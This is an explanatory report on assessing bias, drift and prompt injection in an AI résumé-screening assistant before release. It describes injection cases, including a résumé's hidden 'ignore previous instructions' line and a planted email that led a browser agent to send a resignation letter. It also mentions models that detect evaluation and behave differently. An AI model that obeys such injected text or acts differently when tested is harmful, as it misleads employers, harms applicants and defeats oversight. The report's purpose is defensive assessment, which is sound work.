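# Algorithmic bias, model drift and prompt injection: how they arise and how organisations assess them before release

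## What the three risks are and what is assessed before release

Algorithmic bias, model drift and prompt injection are three ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system can go wrong once people depend on it. *Algorithmic bias* is a systematic difference, unjustified by the system's purpose, in how the system treats or serves groups of people. *Model drift* is a change in a system's performance or behaviour after release, caused by changes in the world, the users or the model itself. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. An organisation has to assess all three before using an AI system, because someone with authority must make a *release decision* to approve, refuse or limit the system's use on the evidence available at that point.

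The three risks are awkward to assess together because a test that works well for one may be nearly useless for another. Bias appears in average results across people, so a single decision rarely reveals it. Drift has not yet happened when an organisation decides whether to release a model. Prompt injection depends on an attacker, who can study a defence and adapt to it.

### An assistant that ranks job applications

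An employer that receives several thousand job applications a year may want software to read them, rank the candidates and write to the ones worth interviewing. Such products are already on the market. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names Greenhouse and Lever as commercial systems that use AI to help filter candidates early in hiring.

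The employer rents a large language model rather than building its own. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it produces answers by predicting one token after another. The model runs on another company's computers, and the employer's software sends text to it and receives text back over the internet. This is called a *hosted model*, and the employer normally has no copy of it and cannot look inside.

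The employer does control the text that goes into the model. Its software places a *system prompt* before each résumé. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines this term in a glossary of attacks on machine learning as application-specific instructions from the model's developer or the application's designer. Here the system prompt might tell the model to score each candidate from 0 to 100 against the job description. The employer also gives the model *tools*. When the model's output has a certain form, the software carries out an action, such as opening an earlier application or sending an email. The assistant counts as an *agent* when it has tools and a goal to work towards over several steps. NIST defines an agent as a program that interacts with its environment and takes self-directed actions towards a goal set by someone else.

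Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equivalent qualifications apply for a post, and the assistant shortlists 40 of the men and 28 of the women. It may have learned this pattern from text about how employers hired in the past. The other 72 women receive ordinary rejections, and the recruiter sees a plausible shortlist.

The assistant could also work well in March and badly in October. Applicants may have started writing their résumés with chatbots, so the recruiter can no longer learn much from fluent prose. The employer may have started hiring for a kind of job that its tests didn't cover. Or the company that hosts the model may have changed the model, or the systems that run it, without changing its name. This last cause is called *provider-side change*, and the employer may notice only that the rankings look odd.

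In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hijacks a system by putting text into material that the system reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a résumé. The attacker needs no access to the system itself, and one sentence can be enough. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes how Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, changed the font of an engineering candidate's résumé to black and found a line addressed to ChatGPT. The candidate had used white text to tell it to ignore its earlier instructions and call the candidate exceptionally well qualified.

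Prompt injection can do worse than give an applicant an undeserved good score. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending information out, because whoever controls the content can then have the data sent to themselves. The assistant has all three, since it holds other people's applications, reads documents from strangers and sends email. Without the email tool, a hidden sentence could still corrupt a ranking, but an attacker would lose the easiest way to get other candidates' details out.

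### Bias and error, drift and variation, injection and jailbreaking

Any screening system makes mistakes, but they amount to bias only when they distort results systematically. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with random error, which "may distort on any one occasion but balances out on the ...". An assistant that misreads one date in fifty, whoever wrote the résumé, is inaccurate, but it is biased if it misreads dates mainly in the résumés of people who studied abroad.

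Statistical accuracy does not rule out discrimination, though, because an assistant could perfectly predict whom the employer would have hired under its old habits and repeat any discrimination in them. This is one reason lawyers use other categories. According to NIST, US courts generally look for *disparate treatment*, where a decision treats someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or *disparate impact*, where a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a group. Disability discrimination does not fit neatly into either category. A disabled applicant may do badly on an assessment because of the disability and lose the job, even though disabled applicants as a group score as well as everyone else. NIST warns that comparing groups can miss this, so an employer that tests only averages has incomplete evidence, however many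 applications it runs.

A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and this is easy to confuse with drift. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that the difference can be subtle or vast. If the assistant gives a résumé 71 on Monday and 75 on Tuesday, the system may not have changed. To recognise drift, the employer needs to run a fixed set of résumés many times before release, record the spread of scores as a baseline, and repeat the exercise later. A shift in the range of scores from 70–76 to 60–66 would suggest that the system has changed.

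A fixed set of résumés can reveal a change in the model but not a change in the applicants. To detect the latter, the employer needs recent applications and trustworthy judgements of how the assistant should have ranked them. Such judgements are often late, expensive or missing, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite, and participants in the workshops they held in 2025 complained of the same shortage. Some participants also asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline.

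*Jailbreaking* is an attack by the system's own user, who tries to get round restrictions on what the model will produce. A recruiter who gets the assistant to write an abusive rejection letter, against its makers' rules, is jailbreaking it. If a candidate hides a command in a résumé, that is prompt injection, and the recruiter is the victim. Willison thinks confusing the two does practical harm, because developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking often dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor and leave their own applications vulnerable.

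People confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, even in official documents. Willison objected in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. NIST's 2025 glossary lists a jailbreak and a *direct prompt injection* as separate entries, both of them attacks by the user. In a direct prompt injection, the user exploits the way an application combines the user's text with the designer's instructions. For instance, a job candidate chatting with an employer's assistant might type in a command. Indirect prompt injection is harder for the employer to watch for because the command arrives inside an ordinary document.

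It is also unclear whether hidden text without instructions counts as prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ and found hidden prompt injections in about 1% of them. More than 90% of the injected texts contained no instructions, only hidden data, such as lists of skills or invented experience, meant to influence keyword matching and similar processing. If prompt injection means that a model follows an attacker's instructions, the share falls to roughly one in a thousand résumés or less. Hidden keywords still belong in the employer's tests, because they can distort a ranking and a filter that looks only for commands would miss them.

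The 1% figure also does not measure successful attacks. Kingery (2026) reports in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article, that for ethical reasons the researchers chose not to test whether the hidden text changed any hiring outcome. Some applicants may have used a template that already contained the text without knowing it was there.

### Who can test what

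The company that builds or hosts the model is the *provider*. The organisation that uses a system built on the model is the *deployer*, in this case the employer. Often a recruitment software firm rents the model from the provider and sells a finished product to the employer, and then all three have to share the testing.

The provider can test the model using its training records and earlier versions, and it can run attacks on a scale that few employers could pay for. It does not have the employer's job descriptions, system prompt, applicants or email tool, so only the employer, as deployer, can test the whole system in its own setting. For example, a provider may find that its model treats men's and women's names alike across thousands of general questions. This is useful but does not show how the assistant will rank candidates for night shifts at a particular hospital.

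The division is even sharper for prompt injection. A provider can measure how often its model obeys a planted command, but the consequences depend on the tools that the deployer has connected. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. He also sees a good chance that the weakness will never be fully fixed, because a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. If he is right, the deployer still needs to assess how much harm one successful attack could do, even if the provider has measured a low success rate.

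Model developers do not know how people use their models unless deployers tell them, a point that Rao and colleagues take from earlier research on transparency. Deployers lack information too. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a research and advocacy group, reports that many organisations have trouble getting the information they want from outside model developers for their impact assessments. An employer in that position has to test the model from outside to learn what the developer does not tell it, but this testing cannot reveal some things, such as the developer's plans to change the model.

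### The usual order of an assessment

There is no single method, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), but most assessments follow roughly the same order. The organisation first lists its AI systems, their purposes, their data and the people they affect. Jodi Daniels, a privacy consultant writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends that it also list likely future uses, and do so before it buys anything. It then assigns each system to a risk tier (Mayer Brown's tiers are unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and estimates how probable harm is. Next, it runs tests. For the assistant, these would measure accuracy, differences between groups and stability, and would include *red teaming*, an organised attempt by people or programs to make the system fail before others do. The organisation compares the results with thresholds, preferably ones it set before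 seeing any results. It might require a minimum *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, and a maximum *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. Someone then decides whether to release all or part of the system. For example, the employer might let the assistant rank candidates but withhold the email tool. Finally, the organisation prepares a monitoring plan with a named owner, a schedule of reviews and a list of events that call for a fresh assessment, which for Daniels include model updates, breaches and outputs that do not look right.

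Daniels discusses tests for accuracy and for bias across demographic groups mostly as part of assessment after deployment. They belong there, but an employer that runs them only then will decide on release without the results and use the system on its first applicants before checking it for accuracy or bias.

### Does the evidence predict what happens after release?

Good test results are useful for deciding whether to release a model only if they still hold after release. Rao and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they will. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use. Some models have performed differently in practice from what even extensive testing suggested, and some have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Their report is based on three workshops and a review of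 87 papers, so it is better evidence of what concerns practitioners than of how often test results fail to hold after release.

How far a finding applies to the future depends largely on the kind of evidence behind it. A theoretical result, such as a proof that no test of a certain type can rule out a certain failure, holds wherever its assumptions hold, so assessors should check whether the system about to go into use satisfies them. An experiment isolates a cause. In a *correspondence test*, the experimenter submits applications that differ only in a signal of group identity, such as a name. In a *backtest*, the experimenter trains or fixes a system on data up to one date and scores it on later data. In *adaptive testing*, the tester changes the attack in response to the system's defences, as a real attacker would. The effect found in an experiment may not carry over to another model or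 prompt, to next year's applicants, or to an attacker more patient than the tester.

Field observations avoid the artificial conditions of the laboratory, but they come from systems already in use, usually at other organisations. The employer has to consider whether its own applicants and tools are similar enough for the same thing to happen to it. A case report, such as an account of a lawsuit or a service fault, can show in detail that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Its value for a release decision depends on whether a test beforehand could have caught the problem.

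Official documents and surveys provide less direct evidence about the system itself. A law or standard sets out what an organisation must or should do, but does not show whether systems that meet its requirements cause less harm than systems that do not. Surveys record what organisations say they do. An employer may truthfully answer that it tests for bias, but this does not show whether the test would have detected the 28 women and the 40 men.

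## How bias, drift and prompt injection arise, and what theory says testing can show

A gap like the one between 40 shortlisted men and 28 shortlisted women can arise at several points in an assistant's development. Its source matters for testing because some causes of bias also distort the records an employer would use to detect it.

### How bias enters a system

One cause of bias is a shortage of examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, fair representation can mean either that the training data match the population or that they contain enough examples of every group for the system to work equally well on each. Data can match the population and still contain too few examples of a small group. If 2% of an employer's applicants trained abroad, a representative sample of 1,000 old applications includes about 20 from them, which is probably too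 few for a system to learn how foreign qualifications relate to the job. Equal numbers don't always prevent bias either. Some researchers traced facial recognition's weaker results for women to training photographs of celebrities. Female celebrities wear more make-up than other women, so the systems had learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female.

A second cause is the labels, the recorded answers that a system learns to reproduce. An employer wants to know who would do the job well, but its files record whom it hired and how managers rated them. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this mismatch *label bias*. In their example, police arrest black people more often than white people for the same minor offences, so a crime prediction model trained on arrests overstates the risk that black people pose. In hiring, managers may rate a woman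 as unreliable for absences that they would overlook in a man.

Collecting more records eases a shortage of examples but does not reduce label bias, because the model only learns to copy the old decisions more precisely. The employer's test data usually come from the same archive, so an assistant that repeats the managers' prejudice will score well. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal shares of favourable outcomes. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution to label bias, though practitioners often switch to an outcome less exposed to prejudice, such as arrests for violent crime. An employer might replace managers' ratings with the results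 of a marked work sample.

Deleting names and sex from job applications does not remove the information, because other details act as *proxies* for it. Raghavan's *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes an Amazon hiring tool that learned from past decisions, in which men predominated, to penalise women through details such as women's clubs and colleges. Proxies are not always obvious. A mathematics degree may help to predict who will program well, but it is also more common among men. Removing a characteristic can also harm the group concerned. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex can overstate the danger from women. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason. An assessor who checks only whether sex is among the inputs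 therefore learns little about how the system treats women.

*Post-training* is a further source of bias in language models. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer turns it into a usable assistant by training it again on examples of good answers and on judgements of which of two answers is better. These examples and judgements are a second set of labels, with their own biases. If the people who rate answers like confident, idiomatic English, the model may learn to favour it in cover letters. Developers also use post-training to suppress discrimination, but a model that refuses an openly sexist request can still rank men and women unevenly, so only experiments can show the net effect on hiring.

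### Why fairness criteria conflict

To measure bias, the employer has to decide how to express equal treatment in numbers. A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, showed how hard this is. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained how both could be right about the data.

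Her result carries over to hiring with four quantities for each group of applicants. The *base rate*, p, is the share who are qualified. The *positive predictive value*, PPV, is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified. The *false negative rate*, FNR, is the share of qualified applicants whom the assistant rejects, and the *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of unqualified applicants whom it shortlists. Simple counting ties the four together:

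FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A is qualified and only a fifth of group B. The formula gives false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.05. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the numbers look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
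| PPV | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| FNR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/200 = 0.20 |
| FPR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The assistant shortlists 50% of group A and 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.4. The employer could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20 by shortlisting 160 of its unqualified applicants instead of 40, but group B's PPV would then fall to 0.5. A recruiter who noticed would have reason to trust the assistant's choices from group B less. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

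Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions. The first is *calibration* within each group, which means, for example, that 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 are qualified. The other two are that qualified applicants have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified applicants do too. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so if those two averages are x and y, the example above requires 0.5 = 0.5x + 0.5y and 0.2 = 0.2x + 0.8y. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the assistant never makes a mistake. The same is true for any two different base rates, so no method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. This applies to human recruiters as much as to software.

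### Replies to the result

Most organisations would accept approximate equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, relaxed the conditions and found many possible models that kept false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV close across groups with moderately different base rates. Their experiments on five real datasets supported this, and a limit on places, such as a fixed number of interviews, could make it easier. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that even approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two findings are compatible because the theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, while Bell and colleagues allow gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. For example, if two groups have base rates of 51% and 39%, and both have a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate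 of 0.2, their false positive rates are 0.21 and 0.13. If the employer also lets PPV differ slightly, to 0.82 and 0.77 respectively, the gap in false positive rates falls from eight percentage points to three. Keeping all three measures close is much harder when the base rates are 50% and 20%.

Some philosophers and statisticians would keep calibration as a fairness criterion and drop equal error rates. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues from an imaginary case in which an algorithm predicts coin flips. In room A, half the people hold coins that land heads 90% of the time and half hold coins that land heads 10% of the time. In room B, the figures are 60% and 40%, so the base rate of heads is 50% in each room. The best possible algorithm reads the chance of heads marked on each coin, ignores the room and predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%.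 Among people whose coins land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 10% in room A and 40% in room B. Hedden would say the error rates differ because room B's coins are harder to predict, not because anyone has treated room B unfairly.

The argument works well for coins, whose chances are printed on them, but an employer's assistant may find group B hard to predict because nobody collected the information that would separate that group's strong candidates from its weak ones. According to Raghavan, Hardt and colleagues think that requiring equal error rates gives decision-makers a reason to collect it. Requiring calibration alone gives them no such incentive, and they can easily satisfy it while discriminating. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who also reject equal error rates as a test, compare this to *redlining*, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and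 credit history. An assistant that gave everyone from the same university the same score could be calibrated for both groups and still discard the best candidates from the less successful universities.

Base rates can also change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide how to behave partly in response to how an algorithm will classify them. They first equalise the error rates by adding randomness to the algorithm's decisions, then adjust the rewards or penalties until both groups behave alike. This makes the base rates equal and removes the conflict. The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for members of different groups, which an employer would find hard to defend if it meant different pay. The method also depends on people becoming qualified, which takes longer than most release decisions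 can be delayed.

Green argues more radically in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) that organisations should first ask what reform might reduce the inequality itself, and only then whether an algorithm has any part in that reform. For the employer, this could mean asking why only a fifth of group B counts as qualified. The Duke Power Company, for example, required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many black employees. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1971 because the diploma had little to do with doing the job. Dropping such a requirement changes the base rates without changing the model. Raghavan doubts, though, that private companies have the expertise or the incentive to analyse social inequality in this way.

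Adding more criteria to the list does not remove the need to choose. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can satisfy any finite checklist of criteria and still violate another one, even when base rates are equal. However, their definition of a criterion is broad. It covers any difference between the groups in the average of some function of the data, so the violated criterion might concern something as harmless as the length of a résumé. They also show that, under certain assumptions about the data, the largest possible remaining difference shrinks as an assessor adds well-chosen criteria, so a good checklist can limit undetected unfairness but cannot rule it out.

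An assessor therefore has to choose a criterion and justify it. The choice depends on whom each kind of mistake harms and how badly. A false positive in court can put someone in jail. In hiring, a false positive gives someone an undeserved interview, and the more harmful mistake is a false negative, which denies an interview to a qualified person. This is a good reason to compare the assistant's false negative rates, but that requires trustworthy labels of who was qualified. The impact ratio needs no such labels, so it is easy to calculate but doesn't account for any real difference in qualifications.

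### How a system drifts

Drift can be described in the same notation. Let X be what the system sees and Y the correct answer, such as a résumé and whether the applicant is qualified. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, define a shift as a change over time in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. This distribution can be written as P(X) × P(Y|X) or as P(Y) × P(X|Y), and the usual types of shift are changes in one factor while the other stays fixed.

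In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the employer advertises on a new site and hears from more career changers, but a given résumé indicates ability as well as it did before. The assistant gets worse only if it was already weak on résumés of that kind. In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, the employer becomes famous and attracts many unqualified applicants. If the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while both error rates stay at 0.2, PPV falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so half of the shortlist is unqualified even though the assistant has not changed.

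*Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), or what the inputs indicate about the outcome. For example, when applicants use chatbots to write their résumés, recruiters can no longer infer much from fluent writing. Fluent résumés also become more common, which is covariate shift, so Rahman and Tabassum do not assume that the types occur separately. The system itself can cause concept drift. When applicants learn which phrases the assistant scores highly, they use them, and the phrases stop being informative.

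Provider-side change can alter the function that turns a résumé into a score even when the applicants and the job, and therefore P(X, Y), stay the same. Providers may have good reasons for such changes. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company had trained a new version of the model behind its browser agent to resist attacks and had already released it to all users. The product's name did not change. An employer whose assistant received such an update would have to repeat its bias tests, because training against one fault can alter other behaviour.

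### Why a held-out test describes the past

Developers usually test a model on data held back from training. For example, they might take 10,000 past applications, set aside 2,000 at random, train on the rest and measure errors on the 2,000. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same distribution, and the test gives a sound estimate of the error rate on further cases from that distribution. However, next year's applications may come from a different distribution. A random split also mixes the dates, so the model trains on some applications from the same months as the test cases, an advantage it will not have after release. Rahman and Tabassum cite earlier research in which models that had passed random-split tests got substantially worse under natural distribution shifts.

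The proportion of new cases limits how much they can raise the overall error rate. If the assistant makes errors on 5% of familiar applications, a tenth of next year's applications are of a new kind, and nothing changes for the rest, its overall error rate will be between 4.5% and 14.5%. The lower figure assumes that it gets every new case right, and the upper figure that it gets every one wrong. Held-out data cannot narrow this range, because they contain no cases of the new kind.

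A backtest does better because it trains a model on earlier data and tests it on later data. Rahman and Tabassum trained their baseline model on loans issued before 2010, then tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. The result shows how the model would have performed under changes that actually happened, and it predicts future performance to the extent that future changes resemble past ones. It cannot predict what a provider will do to a hosted model.

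Even in theory, monitoring a model's inputs alone after release cannot detect all drift. An employer can detect a change in P(X) by comparing this month's résumés with last year's, without knowing who was qualified. But concept drift can leave P(X) unchanged, and then no analysis of the résumés alone can detect it.

### Why a model can confuse data with instructions

Applicants who hide commands in their résumés exploit a property of language models that has no close parallel in older software. David C explains this property by comparing it with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a recruitment site looks up applicants by pasting whatever a visitor types in the name box into an SQL command. An attacker can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Programmers solved this with *parameterised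 queries*, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

A language model receives the system prompt, the job description and the résumé as one stream of tokens, with no separate channel for data, and predicts what comes next. Developers can put markers around the résumé or train the model to give the system prompt priority, and David C agrees that this makes attacks harder. But the markers are only more tokens, and the priority is a learned behaviour that unusual text may override. He warns against relying on filters for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways. He prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with powers that somebody with fewer powers can trick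 it into using. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they can only reduce the risk from a language model. He adds that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use one for the job.

OpenAI came to a similar conclusion in December 2025, when it wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its own automated attacker had planted an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user later asked OpenAI's browser agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

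Both are judgements by experienced engineers, offered without proof. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and calls prevention impossible in the general case. A reader objected in the comments that the paper he links to is about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Models have improved a great deal. In the benchmark Schneier discusses, a single attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the technology site The Decoder ran the even more hopeful headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. However, a low success rate does not show that the software enforces a boundary between trusted and untrusted text.

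### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

The employer can build such a boundary outside the model. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code, which behave the same way whatever the model has read. He likes a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A stranger who sends a résumé has no right to read other applications or send email from the company's account, so a model reading the résumé should not be able to either.

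The employer could give the assistant's model one résumé at a time and no tools. Ordinary code would reject any output other than a whole number from 0 to 100. A separate program would rank the candidates by these numbers and, once a recruiter had approved the list, send a standard invitation to the address on each application form. A command hidden in a résumé could still make the model return 100, but the model would have no other candidate's details to leak. This protection works however clever the command is, provided the code is correct.

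These restrictions make the assistant less useful. It can no longer compare two candidates side by side, follow a link to a portfolio, look up an earlier application or answer a candidate's question in its own words. If recruiters have to approve every step, it also saves them less time. OpenAI acknowledges that the generality that makes a browser agent useful also widens the risk. It advises users to give the agent narrow tasks and keep it logged out of websites where possible, which also limits what it can do for them. How much usefulness is lost depends on the job. An assistant can still score résumés quite well under these restrictions, while an agent built to handle an inbox may have little left to do.

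### Average cases and worst cases

Tests for bias and drift mostly estimate averages. If the employer draws test applications at random, the sample average approaches the true one as the sample grows, and a statistician can calculate a margin of error. Security depends on the worst text that anyone might write, and a sample of failed attacks gives no margin of error for that. Willison (2026) argues that 6,000 failed attempts guarantee nothing against somebody with a more sophisticated approach. If future attacks were random draws from the same pool as those 6,000, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 2,000 would succeed. That limit does not apply to an attacker who has studied the failures, because such an attacker does not choose attacks at random from that pool.

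Even with a low average success rate, at least one attack is likely to succeed if enough people try. At a rate of 0.2%, a thousand independent attempts have an 86% chance of producing at least one success. An organisation might tolerate that if a success meant one undeserved interview, but hardly if it released every applicant's personal data.

Bias has a worst case too, and averages can hide it. An assistant can treat men and women alike on average, and older and younger people alike, but still treat older women unfairly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, and few employers have enough applicants to test them all, so some group may fare badly without anyone noticing. Removing the email tool guarantees that the assistant can't send email, but no code can guarantee that it treats every group fairly or that a hidden command won't inflate a score. For both risks, the employer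 has to rely on estimates and on recruiters who read some of the résumés, including ones that the assistant ranked low.

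## How each risk is measured, with worked numbers

The employer can measure each of the three risks before it releases the assistant. The employer and its figures are imaginary, but auditors and security testers use the same formulas on real systems.

### Impact ratios and chance

In a trial on 500 past applications, the assistant shortlists 240 of 400 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so group B's impact ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Under the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The rule comes from US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines (EEOC, 2024). The agency has moved to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

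The ratio does not account for sample size. Suppose the employer had instead run a pilot on 100 applications, and the assistant had shortlisted 48 of 80 from group A and 9 of 20 from group B. The ratio would again be 0.75, but shortlisting one more applicant from group B would have raised it to 0.83.

A *two-proportion z-test* measures how surprising a gap would be if the assistant really selected both groups at the same rate. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use the pooled version, which combines the groups to find an overall selection rate, p. It then divides the gap by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

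z = (sB − sA) / √(p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB))

Here sA and sB are the selection rates, and nA and nB are the numbers of applicants. In the full trial, p is 285/500, or 0.57, the denominator is 0.055, and z is −0.15/0.055, or about −2.7. In the pilot, p is the same, but the denominator is 0.124 and z is about −1.2. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is *statistically significant*, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

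| | Full trial | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Group A shortlisted | 240 of 400 | 48 of 80 |
| Group B shortlisted | 45 of 100 | 9 of 20 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.60 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 1.26 |

The last row gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The pilot results are consistent with an assistant that selects group B less than half as often as group A, but also with one that favours group B, so they can't show which group, if either, the assistant favours. The full trial is good evidence of a real difference, although the true ratio could still be above 0.8.

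An employer that applied the four-fifths rule to pilots of this size would often be wrong. If the assistant selected 60% of both groups in the long run, group B's ratio would still fall below 0.8 in about 15% of such pilots. If the true rates were 60% and 45%, the ratio would be 0.8 or above in about two pilots in five. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, written when the rule was new, showed that the rule can cause large errors of both kinds. To have an 80% chance of a significant result when the true rates are 60% and 45%, the employer would need roughly 430 applicants from group A and 107 from group B.

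The z-test is an approximation that works poorly on small samples. The audit criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) call for Fisher's exact test when a sample has fewer than 30 cases. For the pilot, this test gives a probability of about 17% that group B would get nine or fewer of the 57 places if they were assigned at random among the 100 applicants, so the pilot is again inconclusive.

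Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the assistant shortlists 6,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 5,850 of 10,000 from another, z is about −2.2, which is significant, but the impact ratio is 0.975. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the ratio because its data include thousands of applicants.

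The EEOC's guidelines allow for both problems. A gap smaller than the rule's limit can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. Whether the ratio falls below 0.8 therefore does not settle the legal question. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) makes this point in its title. The ratio and the significance test give different results in the earlier example of 40 men and 28 women shortlisted from 100 of each, where the ratio is 0.70, well below the limit, but z is only −1.8.

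The same z-test can compare false negative rates by counting rejections among qualified applicants instead of selections among all applicants. This usually makes the sample much smaller. If only 30 of the 100 applicants from group B are qualified, that group's sample falls to 30.

### Testing many jobs and groups at once

An employer that recruits for 20 jobs should test the assistant on each job separately, because a combined figure can hide opposite biases. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The assistant shortlists 60 men and 30 women for the first, and 30 men and 60 women for the second. The impact ratio for each job is 0.5, but the combined ratio is 1, because the assistant has shortlisted 90 of the 200 men and 90 of the 200 women. Bommasani and colleagues give the starker example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

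Testing each job separately makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the assistant treats everyone alike. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each job would be tested at the 0.25% level. This makes false alarms rare but misses many real differences.

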